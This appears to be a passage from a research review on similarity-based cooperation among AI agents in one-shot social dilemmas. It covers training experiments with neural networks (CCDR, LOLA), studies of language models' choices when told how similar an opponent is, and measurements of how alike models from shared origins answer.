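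The difference game works in the same way. In its central example, when Alice lowered her cut-off slightly from 1, her agent's probability of cooperating fell by 2d and Bob's fell by d. Bob's agent followed half of the change, as if the copying probability b were 1/2. That value can support cooperation only if G is at least 2, which is the condition Oesterheld and colleagues found, but here a causal reasoner can accept it.

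## Whether learning agents find similarity-based cooperation

A careful principal could write the cooperative policies of the difference game by hand. But neural networks learn their policies through training, which changes their parameters in small steps that raise their payoff, and training may never reach the cooperative policies.

Suppose Alice and Bob each start with a random network in the one-shot dilemma. Bob's network reacts to the difference score haphazardly, so it doesn't reward Alice's network for resembling it. Her best response is to defect, and once her network defects, his best response is to defect too. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues call this a bootstrapping problem. As with cut-offs, a policy that rewards similarity benefits a player only if the other player already has one.

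Training an agent against an exact copy of itself doesn't always lead to cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents using a common form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, learned to defect against their own copies. Agents using some other methods learned to cooperate. Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no earlier work that modelled learning between agents that are similar but not identical.

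### A dilemma in which cooperating takes skill

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is a single move. Oesterheld and colleagues wanted a game where cooperating is hard to learn and where repetition and reputation could not explain any cooperation. They designed the *high-dimensional prisoner's dilemma*, a one-shot game in which players cooperate by approximating one complicated function and defect by approximating another.

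Each function turns ten numbers into three. For each of the three outputs of the cooperative function, f_C, the researchers picked a random subset of the ten inputs, and the output is the sine of their sum. They built the defecting function, f_D, in the same way from other random subsets. A player's action is also a function from ten numbers to three. If Alice plays a and Bob plays b, her payoff is

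−[D(a, f_D) + G × D(b, f_C)] / D(f_C, f_D),

where D is the average distance between two functions' outputs over 50 fixed inputs. Alice loses when her function is far from f_D, and she loses G times as much when Bob's is equally far from f_C.

The experiments used G = 5. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −6. Adding 6 to every figure gives 5, 1, 6 and 0, the usual payoffs for G = 5. Unlike in the usual game, a player can also choose a function somewhere between f_C and f_D, or far from both.

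Each policy is a network with about 9,000 parameters and eleven inputs: the ten numbers and the difference score. Full transparency would have added about 9,000 inputs instead of one.

To compute the score, the researchers ran both networks on 50 test inputs and averaged the distance between their outputs. Each test input combined one of the 50 fixed points with a made-up difference score between 0 and 0.2, so the comparison covered the networks' responses to a range of scores. Each player saw this average plus its own random noise between 0 and 0.1.

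### Pretraining against copies and random networks

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to solve the bootstrapping problem by pretraining each player's network separately with a method called *Cooperate against Copies and Defect against Random* (CCDR).

1. Calculate the network's payoff against an exact copy of itself, with no noise in the score. The score is then 0.
2. Calculate its average payoff against 100 randomly generated networks.
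3. Adjust its parameters to increase the sum of these two payoffs.
4. Repeat this for 100 steps.

Any change to the network also changes its copy, so the network does better against the copy by cooperating. Cooperating with a random network brings no such benefit, so the best response is to defect. In all 28 runs, pretraining produced a network that cooperated at low scores and moved gradually towards defection as the score rose.

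Pretraining took about 30 seconds per network on a laptop, but it steers the networks strongly toward cooperation because it changes both copies at once. The experiment therefore tests whether existing cooperation survives self-interested training, not whether such training finds cooperation unaided.

### What survives self-interested training

After pretraining, the players trained against each other by *alternating best response*. Alice's network changed to increase her payoff while Bob's stayed fixed, then Bob's changed while hers stayed fixed. In each of 1,000 rounds, both players tried 1,000 small changes and kept only those that did not lower their payoff. If each player always found an exact best response and the process converged, the result would be a Nash equilibrium.

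Without pretraining, the players generally ended in mutual defection. Their average payoff over 26 runs was −5.26, slightly worse than the −5 for perfect mutual defection. Payoffs below −5 are possible because a network's function can be further from f_C than f_D is.

With pretraining, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. If both networks lay on a straight line between the two functions, that average would put them about 56% of the way from defection to cooperation. But the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.19, and the lowest payoff in a successful run was −4.85, barely better than mutual defection. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, which fits the theorem on equal payoffs.

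Training by small steps can stall before it reaches an equilibrium. To check for this, Oesterheld and colleagues made 10,000 small random changes to each final network. In 25 of the 26 successful runs, none of the changes raised the player's payoff. Three changes raised it in the other run. Before the alternating training, almost half of such changes raised it. The final policies therefore seem stable against small changes, although a larger change might still raise the payoff.

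### Why the networks unlearned some cooperation

The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining, but they quickly lost part of it when they trained against each other. Pretraining teaches a network what to do at a score of 0 and at the high scores that random networks produce. It does little to determine how quickly cooperation should fall between those scores, which is what deters the other player from defecting slightly more.

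With G = 5, Bob gains from cooperating less unless Alice's cooperation falls by at least a fifth as much as his. If both cooperate fully and he reduces his cooperation to 70%, he gains 0.3. If Alice's network responds by cooperating 95% of the time, he loses 0.25, so he still comes out ahead. If it drops to 90%, he loses 0.5 and would do better to cooperate fully. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that CCDR sometimes produces networks that respond too weakly, and so cooperate with opponents that are too different. Bob may also be able to cut his cooperation mainly at the scores that come up in play, which has less effect on an average over many test inputs.

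Random opponents are a poor substitute for trained ones because they are too easy to recognise. A random network usually differs greatly from a pretrained one, whereas an opponent trained to exploit Alice may differ only slightly from her network. Learning to tell copies from random networks therefore does not prepare Alice's network for such an opponent.

In other games, the best response to a random opponent may be a mistake. In the earlier version of chicken, where each driver loses 10 in a crash, going straight against a driver who swerves half the time loses 4.5 on average, while swerving loses only 0.5. Training with CCDR would therefore make a network swerve when its opponent looks different. Bob could exploit this by submitting a network that looks different and always goes straight. He would get 1, instead of the 0 that each player gets when two similar networks both swerve.

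### Learning that anticipates the other side's learning

In alternating best response, each player treats the other's policy as fixed, although the other player is also learning. In *opponent shaping*, a player takes the other's learning into account and tries to steer it. The best-known method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and co-authors published in 2018.

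Let Alice's parameters be a and Bob's be b, and let V be Alice's payoff. Ordinary training changes a to increase V(a, b). LOLA changes a to increase V(a, b + ηg), where g is the direction of Bob's next learning step and η is the assumed size of that step, called the lookahead. Since g depends on a, a policy that rewards similarity can increase V(a, b + ηg) even before Bob has responded to the policy, because it gives him a reason to learn to cooperate. This could solve the bootstrapping problem without special pretraining.

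Oesterheld and colleagues tried LOLA on random networks in the high-dimensional dilemma. They tested 128 combinations of settings, running each five times for 30,000 steps. With six of the combinations, both players ended at least three of the five runs doing better than mutual defection. They then ran each of these combinations 20 more times, and the number of successful runs per combination ranged from 1 to 12.

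They also checked whether the cooperation persisted under alternating best response. With the two best combinations for this test, 25 of 40 further runs ended with both players better off than under mutual defection. Payoffs in these successful runs averaged only about −4.3. LOLA can therefore find similarity-based cooperation from scratch, but much less reliably than CCDR preserves it.

LOLA was also unstable. Payoffs often changed sharply in a single step, sometimes falling well below those of mutual defection, and LOLA could unlearn the cooperation it had found. In one of the clearest successes, the players were still cooperating after the alternating training, but none of four other runs with the same settings and different random starting points produced significant cooperation.

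LOLA and alternating best response also have a practical problem. Agents see only one number about each other when they play, but both methods use the other player's network during training. Rival companies would seldom give each other this access. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this requirement once an agent is in use. The researchers trained a separate network to produce a learning rule, which then updates the agent's policy using only the agent's own experience and payoffs. The method had the highest average score in a tournament against established opponent-shaping methods. But the tournament used repeated games, so it is not clear that the rule would find cooperation in a one-shot game with a similarity score.

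### An earlier experiment with transparent agents

Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, had already found that ordinary learning fails in a one-shot dilemma between agents that can predict each other. The payoffs were ten times those for G = 3, so each player got 30 from mutual cooperation and 10 from mutual defection.

Each agent had only a few parameters, which set how often it based its action on a prediction of the other agent's action, and how likely it was to cooperate after predicting cooperation, after predicting defection, or without making a prediction. To stop the agents from predicting each other forever, each had to act without a prediction at least 0.1% of the time. The possible policies therefore included one much like the simulating program described earlier, which occasionally cooperates without predicting and otherwise copies the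 action it predicts.

Ordinary learners always ended up defecting. When they started close to the simulating program, they cooperated at first, but cooperation began to decline after a few hundred steps. Against an opponent that nearly always copies, cooperating unconditionally is slightly better than copying, because then a single predicted defection can't set off retaliation. Both agents therefore drift towards unconditional cooperation, which removes the penalty for defecting. Two LOLA learners averaged about 29, compared with 30 for full mutual cooperation.

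The similarity score discourages this drift. A network that cooperates at every score looks different from one that cooperates only at low scores, so it receives less cooperation. Alice lost for the same reason in the earlier example, when she set her cut-off above Bob's. This may help explain why ordinary training preserved some cooperation in the high-dimensional dilemma, although the two experiments also differed in their payoffs and available policies.

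Hutter also found that opponent shaping can backfire in the game of chicken. A learner with a lookahead of 3 took advantage of one with a lookahead of 1, averaging 33 to its opponent's 9.8. When both used a simplified version of LOLA with a long lookahead, each predicted that the other would give way, and they could crash.

### Cooperation learned over repeated rounds

More recent work gets networks to cooperate without a similarity score or access to each other's parameters. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used a 100-round dilemma, with 1 subtracted from each of the payoffs for G = 2. The networks could base each move on the whole history of the game.

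Each network played half of its games against another learning network and half against an opponent with fixed, randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each outcome of the previous round. The network was not told which kind of opponent it faced. Under these conditions, the learning networks came to cooperate with each other.

Weis and colleagues traced this to three steps, which they tested separately.

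1. **Adapting to the opponent.** A network that trained against the simple opponents learned to work out from their moves how they played, and to switch to the best response within the same game.
2. **Extortion.** This adaptability made the network exploitable. A new network that trained against it, while its parameters stayed fixed, learned to make cooperation worth its while but keep most of the benefit.
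3. **Mutual pressure.** When two extorting networks trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and training reinforced this cooperation.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) found a similar process, but it relied on a fixed division between ordinary learners and learners that shaped them. In the newer experiment, each network plays both roles, adapting within a game and learning to shape its opponents over many games.

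Cooperation disappeared when the networks trained only against each other. It also disappeared when the researchers told each network whether its opponent was another learning network and, if not, exactly how that simple opponent would play. The label "learning network" stays the same if the other network switches to defection, so it can't deter defection as a difference score can. The networks also didn't have to identify their opponents, so they had no need for the adaptability that makes extortion possible.

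This mechanism depends on repetition, because an agent learns about the other from its past moves and responds in later rounds. A one-shot game allows neither. Evidential reasoning does not seem to be necessary. One of the two learning methods was a practical approximation of Meulemans and colleagues' embedded Bayesian agents, which predict their own actions as well as those of others. The other was a standard method without self-prediction, and it also led to cooperation, though less stably. When two extorting networks trained with the standard method, they moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to defection.

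### Recent extensions

The closest recent work on partial information in one-shot games uses ready-made programs instead of training networks. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs playing a dilemma equivalent to G = 3. Programs that earned more became more common. Each program received incomplete information about its opponent and cooperated if that information made it likely enough that the opponent was one it was designed to cooperate with.

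Cooperation appeared abruptly as the information improved. In one series of simulations where the programs required 80% confidence, every population defected when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, and every population cooperated fully when it removed 48%. Removing 14% was enough if the programs required only 50% confidence, but they needed full transparency if they required certainty. These thresholds depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, which affects how some of the programs play each other. Under the opposite assumption, good information still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

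These populations avoided part of the bootstrapping problem because they contained conditional cooperators from the start. Selection only had to make those programs more common, whereas a network has to learn such a policy starting from random parameters.

Another approach is to have language models write the policies. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a method in which a model reads the source code of an opponent's policy, writes a program that responds to it, and refines that program. This applies best-response learning to fully transparent agents. In 2023, Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no success in doing so with general-purpose networks. But the method requires the opponent's code, which a similarity score is meant to make unnecessary.

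No one seems to have published a replication of the high-dimensional experiment or a version with much larger networks. Oesterheld and colleagues suggested giving agents more realistic evidence of their similarity and conjectured that agents could cooperate if they could tell that similar learning procedures had produced their policies. Kundu and colleagues have since tested language models by stating a degree of similarity in the prompt, but they did not train the models to respond to it.

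## How language models act when told how similar they are

The networks in the high-dimensional dilemma had to learn how to respond to a similarity score. Researchers can test language models without extra training by describing the game in a prompt, stating how similar the other player is and asking for a move. Kundu and colleagues did this with nine models.

In the first part of the study, the percentages were not based on any measurement, and a model's answer could not change the percentage the other player saw. The signal reason therefore did not apply, so only the correlation reason could justify cooperating out of self-interest.

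Without a similarity signal, recent models rarely cooperate. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that these models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, whether or not they reason at length first. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde reports that six models averaged 0.072 across four games, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (full cooperation). Only GPT-4o, an older model, sometimes cooperated.

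### The wording of the prompt

Kundu and colleagues gave each model the payoffs for G = 2 and told it to maximise its own points. They labelled the actions A0 and A1 so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" could not influence the choice. They then gave the model a statement about similarity and asked for a probability for each action. The stated similarity ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10%. They also tried one prompt that didn't mention similarity and another in which a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Because a model's answers can vary, they collected ten responses for each decision.

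The first wording was "you are X% similar to your opponent". The models' *reasoning traces*, the text they write while working towards an answer, showed at least three interpretations: a general likeness, perhaps in style or values; an X% chance that the two answers were correlated; and an X% chance that both answers came from the same probability distribution. These interpretations can lead to different decisions.

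In the final wording, the percentage described how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions when they face the same strategic problem. The wording also included a line that each agent was independently trying to maximise its own points, so that models would not take the similarity statement as an instruction to coordinate. Each model was also told that the other agent could see the same information.

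This wording reduced the ambiguity, but it may have hinted to the models that the number ought to matter, because the statement began with "Here is the twist". Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B also cooperated to some extent when told only that a score existed. Some of the cooperation may therefore be a response to the mention of similarity, whatever the number.

### What happened as the stated similarity rose

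Six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

| Model | Behaviour as the stated similarity rose from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switched sharply from defection to cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Switched gradually, over several levels |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Also moved from defection to full cooperation |
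| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated up to 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then returned to defection |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defected |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both actions at every level and cooperated slightly more as similarity rose |

With G = 2, the threshold for an evidential reasoner is 50% under the copying interpretation and 75% under the matching one. A model that cooperates fully at 60% behaves as if it used the copying interpretation. If it doesn't cooperate fully until 80%, it could be using either.

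Ten responses are enough to show a change from full defection to full cooperation, but not to show exactly where it happens. If a model cooperated in 10% of its responses, a set of ten would contain no cooperation about a third of the time. Claude's peak of 70% is uncertain by about 15 percentage points in either direction, but the drop from there to zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Changing the payoffs and the reasoning effort

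If the models were weighing expected payoffs, multiplying every payoff by the same number should not change their choices, and raising G should make them cooperate at lower levels of similarity. Kundu and colleagues tested both predictions on five of the models: Gemini, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemma.

Multiplying the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference. Raising G to 5 lowered the copying threshold from 50% to 20%, and raising it to 10 lowered the threshold to 10%. With these higher values of G, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully once similarity reached a level between 10% and 30%. Claude also cooperated more at lower levels, but still returned to defection near 100%. GPT-5.4 mini kept defecting.

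This is some of the best evidence that the cooperating models take the payoffs into account rather than cooperating whenever the percentage is high. It is not conclusive, because a larger G also makes cooperation more attractive for other reasons, as it did for people in Fischer's experiments. But a general preference for cooperation would not explain why these models defect when the prompt doesn't mention similarity.

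In another version, the models saw only how each player ranked the four outcomes, not the payoffs. A ranking isn't enough to calculate a threshold. According to their reasoning traces, the models filled in numbers themselves, usually the payoffs for G = 2 or a rescaled version. The general pattern stayed the same, but the models cooperated much less at the similarity levels where they were switching between defection and cooperation.

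The researchers also ran Gemini at four levels of reasoning effort. It switched from defecting to cooperating most gradually at low effort and very sharply at high effort, which is closer to the rule derived from the payoffs, to defect below 50% and cooperate above it. At the lowest setting, Gemini gave only a decision and wrote no reasoning, but it behaved in broadly the same way.

### "30% different" instead of "70% similar"

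A player who is 70% similar is also 30% different, so replacing one description with the other should not affect a decision based on expected payoffs. The new wording barely changed how Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini played, and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. Gemma stopped cooperating unless the other player was 0% different, and Claude defected at every level of difference. Using "dissimilar" instead of "different" had much the same effects.

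Gemma's results are hard to reconcile with a stable decision rule. When G rose, Gemma's behaviour changed much as the theory predicts, but rewording the message without changing its information almost eliminated cooperation. The word "different" may lead the model to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, and so to treat defection as the dominant action. Whatever the cause, a company that wanted its agents to cooperate based on a similarity score would have to test the exact message they receive.

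### Three players and other games

The three-player public goods game used a multiplier of 1.5, so each contributed unit returned 0.5 units to every player. For simplicity, the researchers gave the same similarity score for both other players.

Only Gemini contributed at high rates, starting at 60% similarity. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time. Gemma contributed only at 100% similarity, and Claude stopped contributing.

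Kundu and colleagues suggest a reason for this. It is less likely that both other players follow than that a given one does. But contributing can be worthwhile even if only one of them follows. Suppose both would otherwise keep their units, and each copies with probability 80%. A player who contributes can expect 0.5 × (1 + 1.6) = 1.3 units, while one who doesn't can expect 1. Contributing is better whenever the copying probability is above 50%, the same threshold as in the two-player dilemma with G = 2. The models therefore cooperated less than they should have under the researchers' own theory, perhaps because they based their choices on the chance that everyone follows.

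Results were more scattered in the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. Gemini behaved much as it did in the prisoner's dilemma. So did DeepSeek, except that it mostly defected at 100% similarity, where charging 5 is the only equilibrium in the researchers' theory. Gemma cooperated only at 100%, and then only about 60% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini again ignored the score, but it chose the lowest price only 50 to 70% of the time, apparently because it was trying to undercut the other seller.

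In the stag hunt, the models often hunted stag even without a similarity signal, since both players hunting stag is already a Nash equilibrium. The signal's main effect was that low scores made the models less likely to risk hunting stag. Below 80% similarity, Claude hunted stag less often than with no information, but still at least half the time.

Behavior in the game of chicken suggests how some models interpret 0% similarity. Without a signal, most models swerved about 90% of the time, as in the ordinary equilibrium. Almost any similarity score made them swerve more, usually every time. At 0%, however, Gemini swerved only 70% of the time and Gemma never did. Their reasoning was that a completely different player would do the opposite, so it was safe to go straight. This is the matching interpretation, since going straight would still be dangerous under the copying interpretation.

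### What the models wrote about their choices

Kundu and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, check every reasoning trace for 17 predefined kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was an important consideration for every model at every level of similarity. Concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of traces. Descriptions of the other player also changed, from an independent agent to a correlated one and then to a predictable part of the model's own decision.

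The researchers also read some of the responses. At 40% similarity, Qwen calculated an expected payoff of 0.8 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, assuming that a player who did not copy it would defect. At 80%, Claude calculated 1.6 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting in one response, and cooperated. The 1.4 follows if the other player does the opposite 20% of the time, which gives a defector 3 in those cases. At 50%, Kimi found that the two actions were equally good. It cooperated in one response and defected in another, arguing that defection was safer if the similarity estimate was slightly wrong.

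GPT-5.4 mini reasoned differently. At 100% similarity, it wrote that defection dominates cooperation and that both players, reasoning the same way, would therefore defect. Claude gave the same argument in a response at 100%. Both models accepted the first premise of the correlation reason, that the two choices would match, but they chose by dominance and used similarity only to predict the other player's choice. An evidential reasoner would instead compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection and choose the better outcome.

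That argument could explain Claude's return to defection. The more certain it is that the other player reasons exactly as Claude does, the more natural it may be to consider what a rational player would do, and the standard answer is to defect. But one of Claude's responses at 80% also contained a dominance argument, so the examples do not explain why its cooperation peaked there.

The traces show that the models can produce the relevant arguments and that they present their cooperation as self-interested, but there are several reasons not to treat the traces as evidence of what caused the choices. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) cites research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its decision. Gemini behaved in a broadly similar way without any written reasoning, which suggests that the written calculation was not essential. The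 prompt described similarity as a likeness in reasoning, so it is unsurprising that models wrote about shared reasoning more often when the similarity number was higher. To show that the reasoning mattered, researchers would have to change it and see whether the decision changed.

### A name instead of a number

A model may be told only that it is playing with another copy of itself. Long and Teplica studied this case in a two-player public goods game with 20 rounds. In each round, each player received 10 points and could contribute any number of them. The researchers multiplied the total contribution by 1.6 and split it equally between the players. A player who contributed all 10 points lost 2 and gave the other player 8, which makes each round a dilemma with G = 4.

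The researchers told each model that it would play either "another AI agent" or a model with its own name. The second statement was false in the two main comparisons, where GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The researchers also told each model to prioritise collective welfare or its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction. They ran 100 games for each combination of instructions.

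A model that used the correlation reason should contribute more when it thinks it faces itself. But when both models had the collective instruction, they contributed an average of 0.4 to 2.8 points less per round. When neither had an instruction about what to prioritise, they contributed 0.1 to 0.5 points more. For two models with the selfish instruction, Long and Teplica's text describes a decrease, but their table shows an increase of 2 to 3.3 points.

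These effects depended heavily on the prompt. In the first version, the researchers repeated the rules and the opponent's name before every round. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on the repetition, and in one game it noted that this was the seventh reminder. The researchers suspected that the reminders had made the models sceptical, so they rephrased the prompts, dropped the reminders and stopped asking for reasoning. The differences then shrank to at most 1.3 points, and several reversed.

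The game was also repeated, so a player could reward or punish the other's earlier choices. The opponent's name might have changed which rewards or punishments a model expected, instead of making it treat its own choice as evidence of what the opponent would choose. The name is also a weak guide to how the opponent will behave, since two copies of GPT-4o with opposite instructions may act quite differently.

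In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel separated the effect of calling the other player a copy from the effect of expecting it to reason similarly. They analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models, and some prompts stated whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. Cooperation that looked like self-recognition therefore came from an inference about how the other player would act.

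This fits the theory better than Long and Teplica's results do, because the correlation reason depends only on how closely the choices are linked. It also suggests why a name has such unstable effects, since each model has to guess what the name implies about the other player's choice. However, Za and colleagues found large differences between model families, some of which responded in opposite ways.

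### Agents that infer similarity from past games

Deployed agents may have no similarity score, only a record of what others have done. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, studied agents built on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models. When these agents planned optimally in simple social dilemmas, they consistently reached stable cooperation, whereas classical game theory predicts mutual defection.

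Their explanation is that these agents work like the embedded Bayesian agents in the group's 2025 theory, which infer from a partner's behaviour whether it is similar to them and then reason evidentially. Meulemans and colleagues had already argued that foundation models resemble such agents because they also predict their own actions along with whatever else they observe.

According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents in this work received two kinds of evidence, the complete history of their games with each other and a record of how both had played against the same scripted opponents. The agents could see this evidence when they made their final decision. Kundu and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately showed their own models only a number, so that the models could not build up a more detailed picture of the other player.

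A detailed history makes the cause of cooperation harder to identify, because a model that has seen its partner cooperate may be reciprocating. Records of each agent's play against scripted opponents are more informative, because two agents that have never met have nothing to reciprocate. If they still cooperate more when their records are alike, similarity is a more plausible explanation.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, March 2026) seems to point the other way. Kang argues that ordinary reasoning models move towards a Nash equilibrium without special training. The agents in this theory learn the other players' strategies from past rounds and gradually learn to respond as well as possible. Kang proved that their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining rounds if, among other conditions, the true strategies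 are among the finite number they consider. Kang also simulated five games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Stable cooperation in a repeated game is compatible with both theories, so they conflict less than they seem to. Kang's theorem concerns games that repeat indefinitely, and mutual cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium of a repeated dilemma. For example, two players might cooperate until one defects, and then both defect forever. With G = 2, neither gains by defecting first if there is always at least a 50% chance of another round. In general, the chance must be at least 1/G, which happens to equal the copying threshold.

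The theories disagree about what agents do when no rounds follow. An embedded agent may still cooperate, but Kang's agents should defect. Most of the models Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated in this case, as an embedded agent might, but only after a prompt told them about the similarity.

### Whether more capable models favour evidential reasoning

A model's response to similarity may depend on how it reasons about decisions, which may change as models improve. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to have more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory. They credit Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues (2025), who compiled a set of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases, with first reporting this trend.

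Some of these questions test capability. One asks whether a person about to face a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should buy and wear a sleep mask. Others test attitudes on matters where decision theories disagree. In one, two exact copies play the prisoner's dilemma, and the second chooses after the first but cannot see the first's choice. The model must choose whether to cooperate or defect. By separating the two kinds of question, researchers can test whether models that understand the problems better also favour a particular theory.

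Better reasoning could make a model cooperate more with agents like itself and defect more against strangers, because an evidential reasoner should defect against a stranger whose choice seems too weakly linked to its own. The trend may therefore be consistent with the finding that recent models defect in one-shot dilemmas, and with work Tewolde cites in which models trained for stronger reasoning cooperated less.

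A correlation between capability and attitude does not show that one causes the other, because more capable models also differ in their training data and in how their developers trained them to answer. A model's stated attitude also may not match its choices, especially when a change from "similar" to "different" is enough to stop some models from cooperating. A more direct test would check whether a model's answers to the attitude questions predict the similarity at which it starts to cooperate.

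The newer models in Kundu and colleagues' experiment also differed from one another. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout, while six others came to cooperate fully. The researchers chose most of the models partly to keep costs down, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems. They also warn that future models may examine the source of a similarity score more critically. If so, an unexplained percentage might no longer lead them to cooperate.

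## Shared base models and shared training as sources of similarity

In the experiments described so far, Kundu and colleagues chose the similarity percentages themselves. Meulemans and colleagues describe how real agents can become alike, either because they come from a shared process, as when several AIs run on one base model, or because they separately arrive at the same solution to a similar task.

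Agents already often share an origin. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that different people may have copies of one software agent act for them, and Kundu and colleagues add that users have reason to pick one of the few most capable models. But a shared origin gives Alice a reason to cooperate only if it helps her predict what Bob's agent will do in the dilemma.

### Copies of the same model

Two agents that run on the same weights share everything the model learned in training. Kundu and colleagues note that exact copies must also have the same quantization (how precisely the computer stores each weight), orchestration (the software that calls the model and connects it to tools) and prompt. If all of this matches and nothing is random, the two agents always give the same answer.

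Two copies of a language model can answer the same prompt differently, because a model usually builds its answer by drawing one piece of text after another at random from a set of probabilities. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how often copies agree. They asked 16 models to name an item in each of 12 categories, such as cities, colours and months, and repeated each question 50 times. One version of the prompt accepted any valid answer. The second offered a reward only if the answer matched another model's, and the third only if it differed. The researchers also put the questions to 301 people, each of whom saw one version. The table shows how often two answers were the same.

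| | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two copies of one model** | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| **Two different models** | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| **Two people** | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Without an incentive, two different models agreed 22 percentage points more often than two people, and two copies of the same model, which have identical weights, agreed another 22 points more often. Agreement also varied widely between models. When the prompt rewarded copies for giving different answers, copies of Gemma 3 27B still gave the same answer 93% of the time, compared with 11% for copies of DeepSeek-R1.

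### Common base models, shared data and distillation

Developers often fine-tune one base model in several ways. The resulting agents share what the base model learned but may differ in anything the fine-tuning changed. Companies may also train separate models on much the same text. These models share information and habits of expression but no weights. In *distillation*, developers train one model to imitate another's outputs. The two can differ in size and design, and the imitation may be poor on inputs the training did not cover.

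It is hard to tell how much each of these routes makes models alike, partly because two good models will agree on most questions by both being right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. This comes closer to measuring the similarity that the correlation reason depends on, because a shared mistake is better evidence of a shared way of thinking than a shared correct answer is.

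Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. The one from Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

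Shared origin modestly increased agreement between models. On Hugging Face, being from the same company raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture, or network design, raised it by another 7.6. On Helm, being from the same company added only 2.2 points. A shared architecture is only a rough sign of shared ancestry, because developers can train the same design from scratch.

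Accuracy sometimes mattered more than coming from the same company. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models, which is six times the effect of a shared company. On Hugging Face, the difference was only about 5 points.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Kim and colleagues rated some of the same pairs themselves. The models' differences from these human ratings were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for two average models from different companies. This figure may overstate how alike the models are, because a mistake in a human rating would make both models look wrong in the same direction. The estimated effect of coming from the same company was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

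Some pairs of models agreed far more often than these averages. Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B, which seem to share a language model, gave the same answer to 97% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, the figure was 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them directly. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell from public information which agents have a common origin. Even agreement this high doesn't show whether the cause was a shared base model, distillation or something else.

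### Similar answers to open-ended requests

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on open-ended requests, which leave models more room to differ than multiple-choice questions do. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests based on real users' messages. They then turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the lists were, with 1 for a perfect match. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models' answers had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

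Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share data sources or may have learned from text that other models generated, which would work like unplanned distillation. They did not test either explanation.

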